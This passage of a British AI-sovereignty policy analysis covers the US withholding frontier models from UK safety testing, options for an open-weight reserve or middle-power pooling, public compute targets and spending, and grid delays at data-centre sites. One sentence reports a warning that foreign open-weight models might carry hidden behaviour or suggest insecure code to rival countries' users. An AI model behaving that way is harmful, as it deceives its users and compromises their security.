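The next interruption came in September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 and, for the first time, left the AI Security Institute out of pre-release testing, as Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute is the part of British AI policy that other countries most admire. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power*, was not surprised, because the testers' access had always depended on the goodwill of American companies and now, officials suspected, on that of the US government too.

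The suspicion soon looked justified. On 25 September, Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) carried a report that US officials had made the request because they wanted to make sure the systems were secure before partners saw them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted the explanation "Because they're American companies". The administration dropped the request about two weeks later, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). On 3 December, the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said in a written answer, published as UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), that the AI Security Institute was still testing the most capable models before their release.

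Access returned both times, after 19 days in the summer and about a month in the autumn, which somewhat supports the case for relying on the US. But US officials made and reversed both decisions, and it is unclear whether British pressure influenced either reversal.

Parliament could make the testing compulsory. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British law. Such powers would help more with a reluctant company than with a reluctant American government, because a company facing conflicting demands from the two governments could launch later in Britain.

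### Negotiating, keeping a reserve or pooling

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left think tank, divided the debate into two camps in its November 2026 paper *Locked in*. One camp accepts dependence and wants Britain to negotiate the best access terms it can. The other wants to spread Britain's reliance beyond the United States and build technology that other countries need. The Tony Blair Institute is mostly in the first camp, though it too wants countries to make themselves indispensable in some area.

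Britain can get its users the very best models only by negotiating, and it already has a framework for this in the Tech Prosperity Deal of September 2025. But the deal is an informal memorandum, and Kirkwood (2026) found in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that it had been only partly revived. Talks restarted in early 2026 but stalled over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules.

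So Britain might have to change its tax or regulation to get reliable access. There are precedents. The United Arab Emirates secured American compute by accepting export controls and limits on its work with China, according to the Tony Blair Institute. Onwurah said that Britain's pharmaceutical agreement with the United States had brought tariff exemptions but also appeared to involve commitments on core domestic policy.

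British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* proposes a better bargain that gives both the US government and the AI companies an interest in keeping Britain supplied. The companies' interest alone is not enough, since Anthropic presumably wanted to keep its foreign customers in June but had to withdraw the models anyway.

Britain would not need American consent to keep a reserve of open-weight models. In its discussion of Singapore, the Tony Blair Institute pointed out that nobody can retract an open model after its release. The government would download several good models, test them, adapt them to British needs and set aside enough British computing capacity to run the most important services. Those services would also need software that can switch models quickly and staff who have practised switching. Some of the platforms that make switching easy belong to American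 cloud companies, so an emergency system should not rely on them.

The reserve would be weaker than the best American models and would become outdated unless developers kept publishing new open-weight models. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and the Tony Blair Institute warned that foreign models might contain hidden behaviour or suggest insecure code to a rival country's users. The business committee worried instead that open-weight models could cause harms nobody can control. Developers cannot recall these models once they are published, which makes them useful as a reserve but also means a dangerous one would remain available. Even so, a reserve is the cheapest protection against a repeat of what happened in June, and Britain could start building one without waiting for anyone else.

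IPPR preferred that Britain pool capability with other middle powers. It concluded that Britain was unlikely, even with ambitious reform, to control a chokepoint alone. A chokepoint is a part of the supply chain that others cannot easily avoid, such as ASML's machines for making advanced chips. IPPR's conclusion is a problem for Kendall's hope of making Britain an indispensable partner. A group of countries might control a chokepoint together, though they would still depend on the United States for frontier models.

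Sharing sovereignty is also one of four routes in Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, alongside specialising, aligning with a superpower and hedging between suppliers. Chatham House proposes common cloud standards across NATO, so that allies can buy together, and a shared set of AI technologies to which Britain would contribute spare compute. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* suggests starting with Canada. Turobov (2025) wants Britain to lead a coalition on common standards and to reserve a rising share of public AI contracts for domestic companies. Those aims conflict, because a coalition has no joint market if every member buys from its own companies.

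European cooperation has a discouraging record. According to the Tony Blair Institute, the market share of European and other allied cloud providers has fallen from about 26 per cent in 2017 to about 10 per cent now, and the Gaia-X project to build a European alternative has struggled. Bargaining together would be even harder. If British hospitals lost access to an American model, for example, the Dutch government would have to risk its own relations with the United States to help restore it. The countries with the most leverage also have the least need to share it. A joint open-weight reserve would require much less of each member, so it would be a sensible place to begin.

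### What Britain would bring to a pool

Britain's most obvious contribution is the AI Security Institute. Other countries were already interested in it when Kendall spoke of working with France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Events in September showed that US officials can take away some of the institute's value, but its staff could still test open-weight models for the whole group, work that a shared reserve would need.

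Britain is also strong in research. Onwurah told the Commons that Britain has less than 1 per cent of the world's people but produces 6 per cent of scientific publications and receives a twelfth of citations. Attracting more talent has been slow, and by June the government's global talent fund had announced only 18 researchers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees potential leverage in companies such as the chip designers Fractile and OLIX, and in Britain's specialised models for science. But one of its examples, the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, belongs to the American company Alphabet.

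The public sector also has assets. Other governments have copied and adapted the code behind the gov.uk website, so Britain could realistically offer them shared software for public services. NHS data could be far more valuable for medical AI, but Chatham House says fragmented systems and a lack of public trust keep it inaccessible.

Britain's presidency of the G20 gives Burnham a chance to bring countries together, and the government has promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs the support of both the United States and China. An agreement among middle powers on testing or shared models would need neither.

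Britain has least to offer in money and computing infrastructure. British Progress put "(some) AI infrastructure" last in its list of assets that Britain could turn into leverage. A shared model might well come from France, where the open-weight developer Mistral is based. Britain would then replace some of its dependence on America with dependence on a closer neighbour.

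## Whether Britain's computing plans are realistic beside American spending

Most of Britain's public computing power for AI is in one machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol. It cost about £225 million, contains 5,448 Nvidia chips and opened fully in July 2025. The year before, Elon Musk's company xAI started up a cluster of 100,000 similar chips in Memphis.

### What the public machines can do

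Isambard-AI can perform about 21 quintillion calculations a second (21 AI exaFLOPS) on 8-bit numbers, which are precise enough for much AI work. Scientific simulations usually need 64-bit numbers, on which the machine is about a hundred times slower. Isambard-AI was 11th in the main world ranking of supercomputers, which uses the 64-bit measure, in November 2025 and 15th a year later, according to Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*. It fell because other organisations had built faster machines.

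Dawn, a smaller machine with Intel chips at the University of Cambridge, fell from 92nd to 117th. Isambard-AI and Dawn made up the £250 million first phase of the AI Research Resource, which gives researchers, small companies and public bodies free computing time. The government then paid for Zenith, another machine at Cambridge. The University of Cambridge's *Government funding boost for Cambridge supercomputer* puts the cost at £36 million and says Zenith would make the university's share of the resource six times bigger by spring 2026.

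The consultancy London Economics evaluated the first phase for the government and called the speed of the set-up "remarkable". Researchers at 43 universities had run 414 projects, and about two-fifths of all users said the machines had led to new innovations, products or services. People who get free computing time are likely to speak well of it, but the number of projects shows there is demand.

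Demand is now outgrowing supply. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that start-ups submitted more than 200 applications in three months, requesting over 67 million hours of chip time. Isambard-AI would need nearly 17 months to supply that much, since it can provide only about 48 million hours a year even with every chip running nonstop. The government doubled the start-ups' allocation, which will leave less computing time for universities unless new machines arrive quickly.

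### Twenty times more by 2030

In DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), ministers promised to expand the AI Research Resource from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 by 2030. They committed up to £2 billion to public computing, including more than £1 billion for this expansion and up to £750 million for a separate supercomputer in Edinburgh.

Britain has made little progress towards the target so far. An online tracker, *UK public-sector AI compute*, counted 22 AI exaFLOPS in mid-2026, with 21 from Isambard-AI and one from Dawn in Cambridge. If Zenith increases Cambridge's capacity sixfold, the total will rise to about 27, or 6 per cent of the target. Almost all of the growth must come from machines the government has yet to build or rent.

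The budget will cover the target only if computing gets much cheaper. At Isambard-AI's price, another 399 AI exaFLOPS would cost about £4.3 billion. The Cambridge expansion, which could use an existing site, was roughly a third cheaper per unit, but even at that price the total would be £2.9 billion. Prices could well fall far enough, because each generation of chips does more low-precision arithmetic for the money, and DSIT planned to spend the most towards the end, with more than £300 million in 2029. The UK government has also earmarked up to £250 million for cloud capacity, which it can add faster than it can put up a new building. The target is therefore achievable, but a twentyfold rise in AI exaFLOPS won't mean twenty times as many chips.

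It also won't keep Britain level with the leading companies if compute at the frontier grows as fast as Clifford and DSIT expected.

### The shelved projects and the two £750 million machines

In August 2024, a month after taking office, Labour shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced. About £800 million was for a supercomputer at Edinburgh that could perform a quintillion 64-bit calculations a second, and £500 million was for the AI Research Resource. Ministers said the Conservatives had never set the money aside, which the Conservatives disputed. The trade body techUK complained in *Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan* that Clifford's plan did not mention the Edinburgh machine.

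Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, revived the Edinburgh project in June 2025 with up to £750 million. Construction began a year later, according to *UK's £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026) by EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre. DSIT had planned to open the machine in 2027, but builders will not finish the site until that autumn. Nation.Cymru's *UK to put £750m towards supercomputer* reported in June 2026 that the tender for the machine had not yet begun, so a 2028 opening looks more likely.

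The government's June 2026 hardware package included another £750 million supercomputer, and it is easy to confuse the two.

| | Edinburgh supercomputer | AI supercomputer announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Scientific modelling and simulation, with some AI | Developing and running AI |
| Programme | Replaces ARCHER2, the current national supercomputer | Part of the AI Research Resource |
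| Site | University of Edinburgh, under construction | Government seeking a host in July 2026 |
| Planned opening | 2027 | 2030 |

Only the second machine will count towards the 420 AI exaFLOPS. The government called its £750 million "new", but it is unclear whether all of it comes on top of the £1 billion already promised for the AI Research Resource.

### £2 billion against $740 billion

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, a total of up to $740 billion. Britain's £2 billion for public computing is worth about $2.7 billion at the exchange rate Reuters used in June in *UK sets out $1.5 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding* (2026), about $1.34 to the pound. That is about 0.4 per cent of what the four companies planned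 to spend in one year. Britain is spreading the money over roughly five years, so its annual spending is closer to 0.07 per cent of theirs.

In 2018, Hogarth assumed that compute was cheap relative to state budgets, but this is no longer true at the frontier. Even the £45 billion a year he suggested would be about $60 billion today, less than half of what Meta plans to spend in 2026. The Tony Blair Institute bases its case against racing to build frontier models on the same rise in cost.

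The comparison is still unfair to the British programme in some ways. The American figures cover the companies' spending around the world, including on Amazon's warehouses, and the companies expect to earn the money back from customers. Britain's public machines are for research that might not make anyone a profit, such as modelling antibiotic resistance, and universities can do much of it with a few hundred chips. A companion study to the London Economics evaluation estimated that public spending on AI compute would return £6 for every £1. That return does not depend on matching Amazon's spending, though the estimate is a forecast and could be far too high.

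Companies will also build most of the computing capacity in Britain, as DSIT acknowledged in the Roadmap. Technopolis, a consultancy working for the government, estimated that national facilities meet about 15 per cent of Britain's demand for advanced compute. Salmon notes that its survey probably over-represented people who already use those facilities, and the real share must be much lower. Technopolis put current demand at 33 to 40 billion hours a year on Nvidia H100 chips, of which Isambard-AI can supply only about 0.1 per cent.

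### Electricity and the grid

Private investors have far more money than the government, but they need data centres with enough power to run their chips. Britain had about 1.8 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025, and DSIT forecast that the country would need at least 6 gigawatts suitable for AI by 2030. The shortfall is larger than the difference between those figures, because most existing data centres can't supply enough power to each rack for AI chips.

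Technopolis expects demand for computing to reach 1.1 trillion H100 hours a year by 2031. Running H100s for that many hours would take about 770 terawatt-hours of electricity, more than twice Britain's total annual use. The forecast can come true only if chips become far more efficient or most of the computing happens abroad.

The government's main answer is AI Growth Zones, areas where it helps developers of large data centres get planning permission and power. DSIT wanted several sites of at least 500 megawatts by 2030, and one of more than a gigawatt. By January 2026 ministers had designated five zones, which they credited with £28.2 billion of investment, though most of that total is what companies have said they will spend. The government also offered cheaper electricity in the Scottish and north-eastern zones and set up a unit to arrange power, planning and customers.

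Stargate UK shows how little some of those promises commit a company to. OpenAI announced the project in September 2025 with Nvidia and Nscale, a British data-centre company, for sites in the north-east of England. Computer Weekly quotes the original terms, under which OpenAI would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in early 2026, perhaps rising to 31,000 later. This meant OpenAI had agreed only to consider renting them. Even the first 8,000 would have outnumbered the chips in Isambard-AI.

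On 9 April 2026 OpenAI paused the project. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), the company said it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) reports that the regulatory complaint was about copyright and that OpenAI gave no date for restarting. By October the news agency AFP was calling the pause a withdrawal. OpenAI was also cutting its spending plans before a stock-market listing, so British electricity prices may not be the whole explanation. But the electricity discount in the project's zone was not enough to keep it going.

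The grid connection is the obstacle at Loughton in Essex. Nscale planned a data centre there with 23,040 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Radar Digital's *Microsoft exits Nscale AI project over power impasse* (2026), and Microsoft agreed to rent the capacity. Starmer called it the "largest UK sovereign AI data centre", although its main customer, Microsoft, would have been American. Based on Nvidia's published 8-bit performance for the chip, the site would provide about 230 AI exaFLOPS, 11 times as much as Isambard-AI and more than half of the government's target for 2030.

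Nscale's AI data centre in Loughton has no firm date for full power, and might not get it until the 2030s, according to Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026). Microsoft, its main customer, confirmed on 19 October that it had pulled out. In BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026), Nscale says it is still committed to Loughton and is looking for other sources of power. It blames a problem with the grid across London and says its other contracts are unaffected. Microsoft says its decision concerns only this site.

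The Loughton site would eventually use 90 megawatts. To get from 1.8 to 6 gigawatts, Britain needs the equivalent of 47 such sites in about four years. It might build a few very large ones, since the Growth Zones are meant to be near power stations and wind farms, but 6 gigawatts by 2030 looks unlikely. Money is a smaller problem than time, since private investors were ready to pay for the Loughton site, which was due to cost £2 billion, as much as the whole public programme.

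### Critics who call the plans hollow and critics who want £20 billion

Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister who later ran global affairs at Meta, dismissed the American investments of September 2025 as Silicon Valley's leftovers. He said Britain was a vassal state in technology because its companies had to go to California for money as soon as they wanted to grow. Clegg has since joined the board of Nscale, one of the companies behind those projects.

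Clegg was right that the announcements made Britain sound more powerful than it was. An American company that rents a building in Essex can leave, as Microsoft did. His point about money also applies to Fractile, which raised much of its £500 million from Californian investors. But data centres are useful to Britain even when foreigners own them. A nearby data centre gives a hospital faster service, and the government can regulate what happens inside it.

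techUK's complaint was more practical. It welcomed the Roadmap but said there was "a lack of detail" on how the government would bring together the skills, infrastructure and technology it needed.

Other critics want the government to spend much more. In September 2026 the British AI laboratory Cosine organised an open letter to Burnham and Narayan, whose signatories included people from BT, PA Consulting and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that they asked for at least £20 billion over five years. The total could include purchase guarantees and joint investment as well as direct spending. It would pay for computing, power and networks for government, defence, universities and important industries. Koopman reports that they also wanted a plan within 90 days, by late December, and a ten-year strategy backed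 by all parties.

£4 billion a year would be about ten times the current public programme but only 0.7 per cent of what the four American companies spend, which is too little to compete at the frontier. It could buy enough capacity to keep essential services running if foreign suppliers cut Britain off. That is a reasonable goal, but it first requires an estimate of how much capacity those services need, and the £20 billion figure does not appear to be based on one. Several signatories would also expect to win some of the work. HPE, an American company, built Isambard-AI.

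In October UKAI, a trade body for more than 270 British AI businesses, asked mainly for a plan rather than a particular sum. Woollacott (2026), in *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*, reports its view that the government's approach is too fragmented. This criticism is more useful than a call for more money, because another £1 billion for computers would not have connected Loughton to the grid. A plan that dealt with power, planning and customers together might have steered the project to a better site.

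Ministers have not agreed to the £20 billion. The Treasury's October package added 0.3 per cent of that amount to the Sovereign AI Fund. To critics who say its programme is too small, the government replies that it always intended public computers to be a small part of the total, with private companies building the rest. That is a fair defence of the £2 billion, but it makes the delays at private sites more serious.

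### British machines with imported chips

Even the computers that Britain owns depend on foreign suppliers. Government Technology's *Compute roadmap to boost AI* notes that the government built the AI Research Resource with Nvidia, HPE, Dell and Intel, and all four are American. If the United States stopped selling AI chips to Britain, Isambard-AI would keep running, but the government could not replace it with anything comparable, and supercomputers age quickly. DSIT wrote in July 2025 that most of Britain's public research systems would reach the end of their lives within 18 months. Owning the machines therefore protects Britain much better against a short interruption in supply than a long one.

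The government has started looking for British alternatives. On 6 December 2026 it announced contracts worth £146.8 million with Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, three British companies developing more efficient AI hardware (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support*, 2026). Their products will go into the AI Research Resource. The contracts use nearly all of the £150 million that ministers reserved in June for British chips, and leave about £250 million of the new AI supercomputer's budget for specialised chips from any country.

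Narayan said the purchases would help the companies get their ideas "out of the lab and onto the marketplace". If the hardware works, Britain will depend less on Nvidia for running AI models, though probably not for training them, and it will still depend on foreign factories.
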